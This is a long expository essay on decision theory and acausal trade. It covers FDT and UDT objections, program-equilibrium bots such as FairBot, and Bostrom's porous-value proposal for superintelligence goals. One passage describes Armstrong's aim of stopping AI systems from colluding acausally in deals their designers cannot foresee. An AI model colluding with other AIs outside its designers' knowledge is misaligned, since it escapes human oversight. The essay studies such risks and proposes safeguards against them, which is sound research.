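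ADT has no rule for how different agents should divide their gains. Identical agents don't need one, since neither can expect to do better than the other by following the same policy. Different agents may have several self-confirming linkings available, each favouring a different agent, and Armstrong says that choosing among them becomes a negotiation. He therefore regards the theory as incomplete without an agreed way to share the gains. Each agent must also know that the other would adopt the same linking, which is difficult for strangers in distant galaxies.

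### How much knowledge to disregard

Academic philosophers have mostly been unpersuaded, in part because these theories require people to act against what they plainly know. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz, who had refereed an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

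The philosopher William MacAskill described a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again. According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take the left box, because if your procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest one.

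Abram Demski, who works on UDT, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that such decisions are optimal given the probabilities stated in the problem. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking the right box costs $100 nearly every time, while taking the left box leads to a horrible death once in a trillion trillion times. In his view, complaining about the bomb is like complaining that a good bet lost. This is a good reason to want to be, or to build, an agent that takes the left box, but a much weaker reason for someone to take it when they can see the bomb and know the bet has been lost.

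Another comment there pointed out that the example omits what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left contains a bomb, so UDT gives the intuitive answer. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, and taking the left box might save the real person $100. In that case the recommendation seems to depend on whether you care about the real person as much as about yourself.

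Guaranteed Payoffs also has drawbacks. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on the other result. People who always refuse get nothing, and people who always pay are certain to gain $9,900. This isn't decisive, because someone who pays after heads has good evidence that she would also have paid after tails, and may pay for that reason without disregarding anything she knows.

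UDT also needs the right prior. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If *p* is the prior chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33 percent, so that 4,950(1 − *p*) exceeds 10,000*p*. It is also unclear how much of its knowledge an agent should set aside when choosing a policy. Omega could replace the coin with a digit of pi, and an agent that had calculated the digit would have to act as if it didn't know the result.

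### Other outputs and other calculators

A procedure's output for a given input is a matter of logic, so asking what would follow if the output were different is asking about something impossible, like asking what would be true if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. These are questions about logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to answer them in general. They assume the agent has been given a correct diagram of what depends on her procedure, and they describe working out such diagrams as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

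Schwarz doubts that the problem has a solution in this form. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the false supposition that FDT recommends two boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. He also asks what an agent should hold fixed when it supposes a different output in one problem. If the supposition also changes what FDT recommends in other problems, the agent may choose an act because of its benefits in those problems. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is at least possible.

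Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that an agent needs only a narrow range of such suppositions. Demski adds that UDT can do without them in simple cases where one agent faces chance events and the rules specify exactly when each choice affects a prediction. The counterfactual mugging is one such case, but an agent dealing with a distant civilisation has no such rules.

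Deciding which things run your procedure is also hard. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of answers where ours shows none, and omits it where ours shows one. If the minus sign means "positive" in that country, the calculator is doing the same sums as ours; otherwise it is doing different ones. He thinks no fact beyond what the sign means there settles which sums it is doing. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a predictor runs your procedure, and so none about what FDT recommends. Demski replies that he needs such facts anyway, for instance to say which physical processes are conscious, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that such facts exist.

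Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's procedure. In another of MacAskill's examples, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Under FDT, this seems to be mere correlation, which would favour taking two boxes, although the case for taking one never appeared to depend on the predictor's method. MacAskill also doubts that there is a clear line between a simple physical cause and a crude predictor, and finds it implausible that a tiny change near such a line would reverse which choice is rational. This may be the most damaging objection for agents in distant regions, because they are likely to know each other only through broad generalisations about how civilisations develop.

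### Who does better

Supporters of FDT often argue that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people one compares. Followers of FDT are less likely to be blackmailed, but among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow CDT do better. He also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Under FDT the man should have children, because if following FDT meant not having them, he would probably never have been born. But having them makes him miserable and gains him nothing, since he already exists.

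Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others and is too proud to give in to blackmail. MacAskill would evaluate character and acts separately, so it can be right to become someone who cooperates even though defecting is the right act. Both proposals explain much of ordinary decency without a new decision theory. They offer less where contact is impossible, since MacAskill's depends on how one's character affects other people, and character has no physical effects beyond the horizon. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) keeps the recommendations of FDT and its relatives but presents them as a way of cooperating with one's past self, in the hope that people will find them less absurd.

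In 2023 Dai wrote that he was not sure UDT was on the right track. He thought the work had mainly shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised. He had doubts partly because UDT assigns utility to whole histories of the world and has no place for preferences about what happens to "me", which people do have.

He also still had no answer to a puzzle from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. You must submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma against one of two TDT agents. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Each TDT agent knows which program you submitted but not whether it is facing that program or the other TDT agent. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT agent expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and your program defects and gets 6. If you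 submit a TDT program, everybody cooperates and you get 5. Yudkowsky suggested that TDT agents might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program to exploit them. He also thought the trick would fail if many people tried it for the same reason, and that AI designers in distant parts of reality who follow the same logic may already form one large group whose choices are correlated.

Dai's list included a more practical difficulty. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own program and work out mathematically which other programs depend on it. People cannot do this, and Dai did not know how they should judge whether their choices are tied to anyone else's.

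## Agreements between agents that can only model each other (2004 to 2014)

In acausal trade, two agents that never meet each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do likewise. The agents can have different goals and different ways of thinking, as long as each can work out what the other will do. Logicians and game theorists have proved that computer programs can reach agreements like this if they can read each other's code. Distant civilisations would know much less about each other than such programs do.

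### Paperclips for staples

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* (2015) gives a simple example. An AI called Clippy wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, wherever they are, and another called Stapley wants the same for staples. Neither can affect the other's region. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants, perhaps because its region has better materials for the other's item. If each makes the item it wants, there will be one paperclip and one staple in total, compared with ten of each if they make what the other wants.

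Armstrong assumes that the two are identical except in their location and goals, so each can expect the other to make the same choice, and both cooperate. Acausal trade in general relies on prediction instead of similarity. For Clippy to make staples, it has to believe roughly the following:

- Stapley probably exists and wants staples.
- Stapley can make paperclips without giving up too many staples.
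- Stapley can predict Clippy, and is more likely to make paperclips if Clippy makes staples.
- Stapley believes much the same things about Clippy.
- Both have the same exchange in mind. If Clippy expects ten paperclips for its ten staples and Stapley considers two a fair price, they may not trade at all.

Sceptics mostly doubt that Stapley's choice would depend on Clippy's. If Stapley is going to make paperclips anyway, Clippy gets them whatever it does and should carry on making its own. Let *q* be the probability that Stapley exists, and let *d* be how much more likely Stapley is to make paperclips if Clippy makes staples than if Clippy doesn't. By making staples, Clippy gives up one paperclip and gains 10*qd* on average, so it should trade only if *qd* is greater than 0.1. If *q* is 0.5, *d* must be more than 0.2. An agent that follows CDT treats *d* as zero, so it never trades.

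The trade also requires Clippy to value paperclips that it had no hand in making. Armstrong shows this by changing Clippy's utility to the number of paperclips minus the number there would have been, on average, if nobody had ever switched Clippy on. When both AIs cooperate, there are ten paperclips. But Stapley can't tell whether anyone switched Clippy on and would have made ten either way, so Clippy's utility is 0. When both defect, Clippy's one paperclip exists only because Clippy does, so Clippy's utility is 1. Clippy therefore stops trading. Armstrong wanted a way to keep AI systems from colluding acausally, and this one doesn't require their designers to know what deals the systems might make.

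Intuitions about such deals can mislead when the parties have some contact. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) contrasts a copy in the next room, whom the agent will meet afterwards, with a copy in another universe, whom it will never meet. Someone who expects to meet her partner may cooperate simply to avoid an awkward conversation.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have a precise model of agents that each know how the other works. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects on the player's behalf. In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard separately described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the standard payoffs, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else,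 the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program and in 2004 introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing only her own. Such an equilibrium can exist even though the programs play only once and nobody has a reputation to protect.

Tennenholtz also proved which payoffs such programs can sustain. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the players must be able to produce the payoffs by choosing their acts independently, and each player must get at least as much as she could if the others did their best to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, so the players can get 3 each, but much less equal deals are also possible. If one player always cooperates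 and the other does so 40 percent of the time, they get 1.2 and 4.2 on average. Programs can enforce this deal too, because the worse-off player would get only 1 by refusing. Reading each other's code makes agreement possible, but it doesn't determine which agreement the players reach, and this leaves room for extortion.

A more immediate weakness of the matching program is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) emphasise this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* by calling it CliqueBot. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, notes that one extra space is enough to make two such programs defect. Players who can talk beforehand might agree on the exact text, but strangers in different galaxies could not.

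Checking for looser similarities in the code may be worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner included such words and defected anyway. To identify reliable partners, a program has to work out what they will do, however their code is written.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that searches for a proof, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. (Logicians can translate claims about a program's output into claims about numbers.) FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

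Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove. This outcome is much less obvious, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do. All of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument, as he had himself.

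The proof depends on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a system of axioms proves "if *A* is provable, then *A* is true", then by the theorem it also proves *A*. Let □*A* mean that *A* is provable. Let *A* be the statement that one FairBot cooperates, and *B* the statement that the other does.

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
2. It follows that if *A* and *B* are both provable, both are true.
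3. Anyone who can prove "*A* and *B*" can prove each of them separately.
4. So □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "*A* and *B*".

Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates. This works even if different people wrote the programs in different programming languages. If the FairBots are identical, *A* and *B* are the same statement and the proof is shorter, as in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). FairBot's design directly implies □*A* → *A*, so *A* follows by Löb's theorem.

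Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if *A* is provable, then *A* is true", it can prove *A*. The short proof uses a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *A* is true". If *S* is provable, the system can also prove that *S* is provable, and from these two it can prove *A*. By assumption, *A* is then true. So if *S* is provable, *A* is true, which is what *S* means. This proves *S*, and *A* follows.

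The theorem leads to cooperation only because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, two copies of it defect against each other by the same reasoning, even though the program appears more trusting than FairBot.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because many things that behave like unconditional cooperators are not making a deal. They imagine a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host seriously ill, and ask whether the host should infect his friends in return. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but not with unconditional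 cooperators. Similarly, Clippy has no reason to give anything up in return for paperclips that a distant civilisation would have made anyway.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. The problem arises even among programs of FairBot's general type. Barasz and colleagues describe one, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. They doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not turn this into a satisfactory definition of the best program.

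FairBot as first described could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is large enough, two such FairBots cooperate. His result also covers pairs of quite different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each raises its limit on proof length when its opponent's code is longer.

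Critch thinks this is a problem for CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so an observer who reasons causally might think that either program would do better to print "defect". But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, since FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will too. A defender of CDT can reply that the players made the important choice earlier, when they submitted their programs, and that submitting a FairBot did causally affect how the other program behaved. This reply works fairly well for programs that exchange code, but it doesn't cover the case of Clippy, whose design Stapley has never seen.

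### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even with its complete code. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld published a simple way to stop this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which simulates the first, and so on, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so the original program cooperates too. If ε is 0.1, the chain has nine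 simulations on average and reaches fifty about once in 200 games. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

With the standard payoffs and ε at 0.1, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 1.4 on average, whereas cooperating would get it 3. Defecting occasionally doesn't raise its average payoff either, unless ε is greater than a third. The drawback of ending the regress this way is that Oesterheld's program, unlike FairBot, sometimes cooperates with a defector, in this case one time in ten.

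Strangers might not choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that a program that simulates its opponent and one that looks for proofs can still cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

With three players, the method can fail because, as Cooper and colleagues show, the number of simulations can grow without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, it starts 1.8 simulations on average, each of which starts another 1.8, and the process has at most one chance in nine of ever stopping. They solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and gives the programs it simulates a shortened sequence so that they run fewer. All of them therefore stop, and none can determine whether it is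 the original or a simulation. With this method, simulation can sustain any result the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her.

Without shared random numbers, some agreements are impossible. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off with too much gets 14. If the other two also try to run off, at least one pirate can still get 14, so the other two can reliably punish him only if both hire a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each. Both must detect what he is doing, but a program can detect only what happens at fewer levels of simulation than it runs itself.

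Suppose one pirate's program defects whenever it runs at least *t* levels, where *t* is the highest number it reaches at least three quarters of the time. To deter this, a second pirate's program must reach *t* + 1 levels at least three quarters of the time. But the second program could also defect whenever it runs at least *t* + 1 levels. Deterring that would require the first program to reach *t* + 2 levels equally often, which is impossible because *t* is the highest number it reaches that often. Therefore, no programs that work purely by simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating.

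Civilisations that have never shared a past have no common source of random numbers, but this doesn't rule out large acausal agreements based on the simplest kind of trade. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation works without shared random numbers if each player's act changes everyone's utility by an amount that doesn't depend on what the others do. Clippy's exchange with Stapley meets this condition, since ten more staples are worth the same to Stapley whatever anyone else makes.

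More basically, nobody has precisely defined the robustness that these programs are supposed to have. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the 2024 work at a conference found this strange. An agent should presumably tolerate harmless differences in its partner and punish real defection, but it is unclear how severely the agent should treat a partner that defects 5 percent of the time.

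### A guess in place of source code

All these results assume that the programs can read each other's code. Oesterheld thinks this is realistic for some AI systems. Two charities, for example, could publish the programs that decide how they spend their money, but people have no source code to show each other. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their model. They ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet".

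Distant agents have to begin by guessing what other agents exist. A civilisation might estimate how often life arises, what kinds of species develop technology and what those species come to want. It could then simulate some of these possible species and judge how many would be running similar simulations. This would give it a set of probabilities for many possible partners it has never observed.

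Agreements between agents that rely on probabilities are less certain than FairBot's. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating until both always cooperate. But if NicerBot adds 5 percentage points, an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time still gets full cooperation and an average payoff of 3.1 rather than 3, so NicerBot is not the best response to itself. The gain is small, but FairBot's opponents have no such incentive to cooperate less.

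Distant agents also cannot know their partner's peculiarities. In his 2017 series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong imagines many people with the same goals, one of whom comes to control all of humanity's resources. By chance, this person reasons about decisions unlike anyone else. Other civilisations can base their choices only on what such a ruler would typically do, so this ruler's decision makes almost no difference to how they treat humanity, and defecting may well be rational. People could not plan to exploit this, because if they deliberately picked an unusual ruler, distant agents might predict that too. If every agent is unusual enough, no trade takes place.

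### Too many possible partners

An agent might imagine far more civilisations than there are atoms in the visible universe. Sceptics argue that even a superintelligence couldn't model them all in enough detail to predict what they would do. If only one possible civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ would reward a particular act, working out what it wants isn't worth the effort, and another might reward the opposite act. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has a similar problem, since there are many possible gods and some might punish what others reward.

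Richard Ngo's *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* (2024) answers that civilisations would trade with broad clusters rather than individual partners. He imagines a future humanity that controls many galaxies, can make large commitments and has accepted something like FDT. This humanity develops a science of how civilisations grow, which Ngo calls psychohistory after Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Ngo thinks a few principles might explain much of how civilisations differ, just as economists can say useful things about markets without modelling every shopper. The most important differences for trade would be in their values and their willingness to trade acausally.

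In his simplest example, civilisations end up in one of two states. Some value happiness above all and keep their citizens in pleasant illusions, while others value truth above all and live austerely to find it. The leader of a happy civilisation could give its people a true understanding of the world without making them much less happy. She has no reason to do this for its own sake, but would gladly agree to it if the truth-seekers made their own people happier in return. Neither side needs to know anything about the other's language, biology or history.

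In Ngo's other main example, individualist civilisations become somewhat more collectivist and collectivist ones somewhat more individualist. This is less convincing, because if each side cares only about the total amount of individualism in the universe, the two changes may cancel out. Both sides gain only under a further assumption, for instance that a little individual freedom matters more in a society that has almost none.

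The civilisations must also agree on terms. Ngo suggests that only a few methods of bargaining may have good theoretical properties. One is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Another is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. A civilisation could work out what each method recommends and divide its efforts according to how many others it expects to favour each one. If the full calculation is too hard, it could look for simple exchanges that two clusters would probably have agreed to if they could have talked.

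The idea of clusters is a good reply to the complaint that there are too many civilisations to consider, because nobody needs to consider each one separately if a few types are common. It also weakens the comparison with Pascal's wager, since it gives an agent some reason to think certain demands are much more common than their opposites. But it relies on a science of how civilisations develop, which doesn't exist and would begin with a single example, our own history. Simulations could add to this, but only as far as their designers already understood that development.

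Other civilisations would also need to sort the possibilities in roughly the same way. Ngo thinks this is more likely if the correct theory is simple, and expects many civilisations to make themselves easy to predict for this reason. He also thinks the best partners would be moderately different from us, because civilisations very like us already do most of what we would ask of them, while very different ones may be too alien to trade with.

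A commenter on Ngo's post, crediting Sylvester Kollin, objected that real agents can only approximate FDT and are very unlikely to choose the same approximations unless they are exact copies, and that exact copies have nothing to trade because they have the same values. Another commenter replied that people already coordinate by roughly guessing how others will behave. They do, but they usually find out fairly soon whether they guessed wrong.

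### How uncertainty shrinks trade

Even if Ngo is right, an agent would be unsure whether any particular kind of partner exists. Armstrong's series shows that this uncertainty reduces trade more than one might expect. Suppose that each of two agents can raise the other's utility by *x* by giving up *x*²/2 of its own, so that small favours require little sacrifice and each further one requires more. If both certainly exist, the best shared policy is for each to give 1. Each then gives up 1/2 and receives 1, a net gain of 1/2.

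Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability *q*. If both follow a policy of giving *x*, each expects to gain *qx* − *x*²/2, which reaches its maximum of *q*²/2 when *x* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.5, the maximum is 0.125, a quarter of what it was when each was certain the other existed. If *q* is 0.1, it is 0.005. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease", because each agent is less likely to have a partner and also receives less from the partner if there is one.

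Having many possible partners makes up for only part of this loss. If an agent has ten candidate partners, each with a 10 percent chance of existing, and must do each a separate favour, its total expected gain is 0.05, compared with 0.5 from one certain partner. This is a more serious form of the objection that there are too many possible partners, because it applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power.

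The loss depends on having to do a separate favour for each candidate. If a single favour is worth as much to all ten, and each of them does favours that benefit all the others in the same way, an agent that gives *x* can expect to receive *x* while giving up *x*²/2. The best policy is once again to give 1, and the expected gain returns to a half. Armstrong similarly argues that larger groups of traders gain more than proportionately from each new member if they can serve several members' values at once. He also thinks that the number of possible agents might be so vast that a great deal of trade happens despite the guesswork. On these assumptions, an agent's prospects are best if it wants something that many different strangers could easily provide.

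## A goal that other civilisations could satisfy: Bostrom's proposal of 2014

People who build an AI could give it a goal that distant civilisations could easily satisfy. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposed an AI that wants a small object, one that takes few resources to make, to exist in every distant region. It could not put the objects there itself, but advanced AIs in those regions could, and in return they would gain some influence over what it does here. Any of them that cared about people like us could use that influence to protect humanity if the first AI's other goals had gone wrong.

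Bostrom was looking for a goal simple enough to program. Programmers could probably make an AI that calculates as many digits of pi as possible, but a superintelligence with that goal would be unlikely to be safe. A better goal might be humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but nobody knew how to write this as code. His fallback, named after the Hail Mary, a long and desperate pass in American football, was for the AI to follow the lead of AIs elsewhere in the hope that some have values close to ours.

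### Copying aliens, or obeying them

In the original version, the AI would copy the physical structures that it believed alien superintelligences would build. Since it could only guess at these, it would need a measure of how close a copy is to the original, and simple measures give bad answers. For example, people see a large human as much more like a small human than like a cylinder of equal size and mass, but a crude physical measure may rate the cylinder as closer. The programmers would also have to define space, time and matter in code.

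In an alternative version, our AI would do what alien superintelligences would have told it to do if someone had asked them. Bostrom imagines a message appearing to an alien AI that describes our AI and requests the source code of a program for it to run. The message is never sent, so our AI works out what the reply would be and acts on that. The alien AI might reply with a program that carries out the CEV of whichever civilisation runs it, or with one that serves the alien AI's own goals.

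This version needs no measure of similarity, but the programmers would have to specify how to find superintelligent agents inside a world model the AI has not yet developed. They would also have to specify how to question those agents about a situation the agents may never face. In a cruder variant, the AI would look for real "beacons" that alien AIs had built because they expected somebody to look for them. The alien AIs would know little about Earth, so they could not do much for particular people here, and they might waste huge resources trying to outdo each other's beacons.

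### A value like a sponge

Bostrom's new idea was to trade with the distant AIs. He calls a value porous if it concerns a vast volume but each agent there can do its whole share with few resources, much as a sponge takes up a lot of space but leaves plenty of room for other things. His example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in each Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. A cookie could be a particular one-megabyte data file. An alien superintelligence could make one with almost no resources, and our AI would give up some control over its own actions in exchange.

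The aliens could then help people on Earth even if they could not work out who those people are or what they need, because they could use their influence to have the AI already here find out. Bostrom also thought that giving other AIs some influence might be decent in itself and might make other civilisations more likely to do the same. He later developed this idea into an account of norms among distant superintelligences.

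The proposal gives an AI something to trade for, but an AI that follows CDT would still offer nothing for cookies, however much it wanted them. Bostrom accepts that his plan can succeed only if acausal trade works and leads to general cooperation. He suggests that a good outcome may depend on this even if nobody tries the plan.

### The utility function

The programmers can add a porous value to whatever other goal they choose. Let *U*₁ be the utility function they would have used anyway, and let *U*₂ be a number from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. The combined utility is

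*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂, if *U*₁ is zero or more

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ − γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂, if *U*₁ is negative

γ sets how much the cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI wanting them even when *U*₁ is zero. If γ is 0.1 and *U*₁ is positive, going from no cookies to a cookie from every alien AI raises *U* by about a tenth. Multiplying matters because *U*₁ may have no upper limit. If *U* were the number of paperclips plus *U*₂, one extra paperclip would be worth as much to the AI as all the cookies in the universe.

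The second line keeps the AI from wanting fewer cookies when *U*₁ is negative. If *U*₁ is −100, a full set of cookies would lower *U* from −100 to about −110 under the first line, but raises it from −110 to about −100 under the second.

The combined function insures against mistakes in *U*₁. Suppose the programmers aim for CEV and get an AI that cares only about paperclips it has made itself. Like the altered Clippy in Armstrong's example, it would gain nothing from acausal trade. With the porous value added, it would still want to please distant AIs. But this works only if the programmers get *U*₂ right despite getting *U*₁ badly wrong. That is possible if a cookie is much easier to define than human welfare, though the rest of the paper shows that *U*₂ is not that simple either.

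### A hundred galaxies

Suppose the paperclip maximiser controls 10¹¹ galaxies, its *U*₁ is proportional to the number it keeps, and γ is 0.1. It wants to raise *U*₂ by one percentage point, from 0 to 0.01. If it gives up *x* galaxies for this and ε is small enough to ignore, it breaks even when

(10¹¹ − *x*) × (1 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 10¹¹

This makes *x* just under 10⁸, or a hundred million galaxies. Bostrom prints 10⁹, which is ten times too many. The formula gives about 10⁹ when γ is 1.

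He then assumes that the alien AIs capture only 1 percent of this amount, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 percent of the decision power within that group. Multiplying 10⁸ galaxies by 0.01 three times leaves 100 that the AI would set aside for humanity, compared with a thousand in the paper. With Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, the number would be about 20.

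The correction barely weakens the argument. Bostrom argues that many human values are resource-satiable, meaning that a small share of the available resources is enough to satisfy them almost completely, and even one galaxy is vastly more than people have now. However, the 1 percent figures are only illustrations, and he also assumes that the other alien AIs are on balance indifferent to humans. If AIs that would use humans in ways we would hate had as much influence as the friendly ones, a larger γ would not make us safer.

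### Choosing a cookie

Bostrom lists five things that a cookie should be:

- cheap for a superintelligence to build, since the object has no value in itself and its cost is pure waste
- easy for human programmers to specify
- hard for another civilisation at our level to discover, since such a civilisation might make cookies without being able to trade
- easy for another superintelligence to discover, since otherwise nobody would know what to offer
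- unlikely to appear as a by-product of something else

He favours a data file, because programmers might be able to define one without describing the physical world. It should have what he calls a semi-obscure Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for strangers to settle on it without talking. The alien AI can make many guesses. If each attempt takes no more resources than a floppy disk, a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) different cookies, while a civilisation like ours could not.

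Bostrom explains why the human genome would be a poor choice for the object our AI wants others to make. The case for it is that AIs built by a species like ours could read the sequence from their makers' cells, while no other AI could find it by chance, so our AI would trade only with AIs that are more likely to be human-friendly. In a small or thinly populated universe, however, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody could make the object. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA would also contain species with almost every other plausible genome, and many of them will have built AIs that want their own. An alien AI could then make nearly any genome, whatever its own ancestry, and expect that some other AI wants it.

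### Counting the cookies

The programmers also have to decide how *U*₂ depends on the cookies. If *U*₂ is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, the scheme may have no effect. For example, if only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, *U*₂ would rise only to 10⁻²⁰⁰ even if every superintelligence made cookies, and our AI would give up nothing noticeable for so small a gain.

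Using the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie avoids this problem, but it rewards an alien AI for copying itself, since each copy that makes a cookie increases that AI's weight. Rival AIs might put as many resources into copies as the influence is worth, leaving none of them better off. Bostrom therefore suggests counting only AIs that did not come into existence because of another superintelligence.

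An AI could still gain by stopping others from arising. Our own AI, for instance, might raise the fraction by preventing new "baby universes" in which nobody would make its cookie. Bostrom considers excluding any AI that ours could have affected, including by allowing or preventing its existence. This would slightly raise the chance that no alien AI qualifies, but he thinks the exclusion may be worth that risk.

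Filters could also select for friendliness. If people thought AIs based on brain emulations were more likely to be humane than AIs produced by genetic algorithms, *U*₂ could count only the former. Bostrom uses this guess, which he doesn't endorse, to show that a programmer might be able to specify an AI's origin long before anyone could specify "human-friendly".

### Too many sellers and too many buyers

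Our AI has limited influence to give away. If a moderate number of alien AIs make cookies, each gets a worthwhile share. As the number grows, the share shrinks until it is worth no more than the resources needed to make one cookie, and cookie production uses up the whole gain from the trade. In an infinite universe, this would happen however few resources a cookie took. Bostrom proposes limiting the catchment area so that our AI cares only about cookies from the *N* closest AIs. Closeness could include similarity to our AI as well as distance. Setting *N* avoids choosing a fixed volume, which would be a guess across many orders of magnitude because nobody knows how common such AIs are.

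The opposite problem arises if many civilisations build AIs that want cookies. Alien AIs will then make a wide range of cookies whatever ours does, so ours can benefit without giving anything in return. If every AI that wants cookies reasons this way, very little trade takes place. Bostrom suggests an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if somebody made it specifically to trade with our AI. The clause could, for example, require one more cookie of type K than there would have been if our AI had wanted type K′ instead.

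This clause could easily prevent all trade, as a similar change did for Armstrong's Clippy. Alien AIs cannot observe which cookie our AI wants. If they rely on a general estimate of what young civilisations choose, a different choice by us would hardly change what they make, so almost no cookies would count. The clause works only if their prediction is detailed enough to depend on our particular choice, or if our programmers and theirs arrive at the cookie by closely related reasoning.

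### Mixing values

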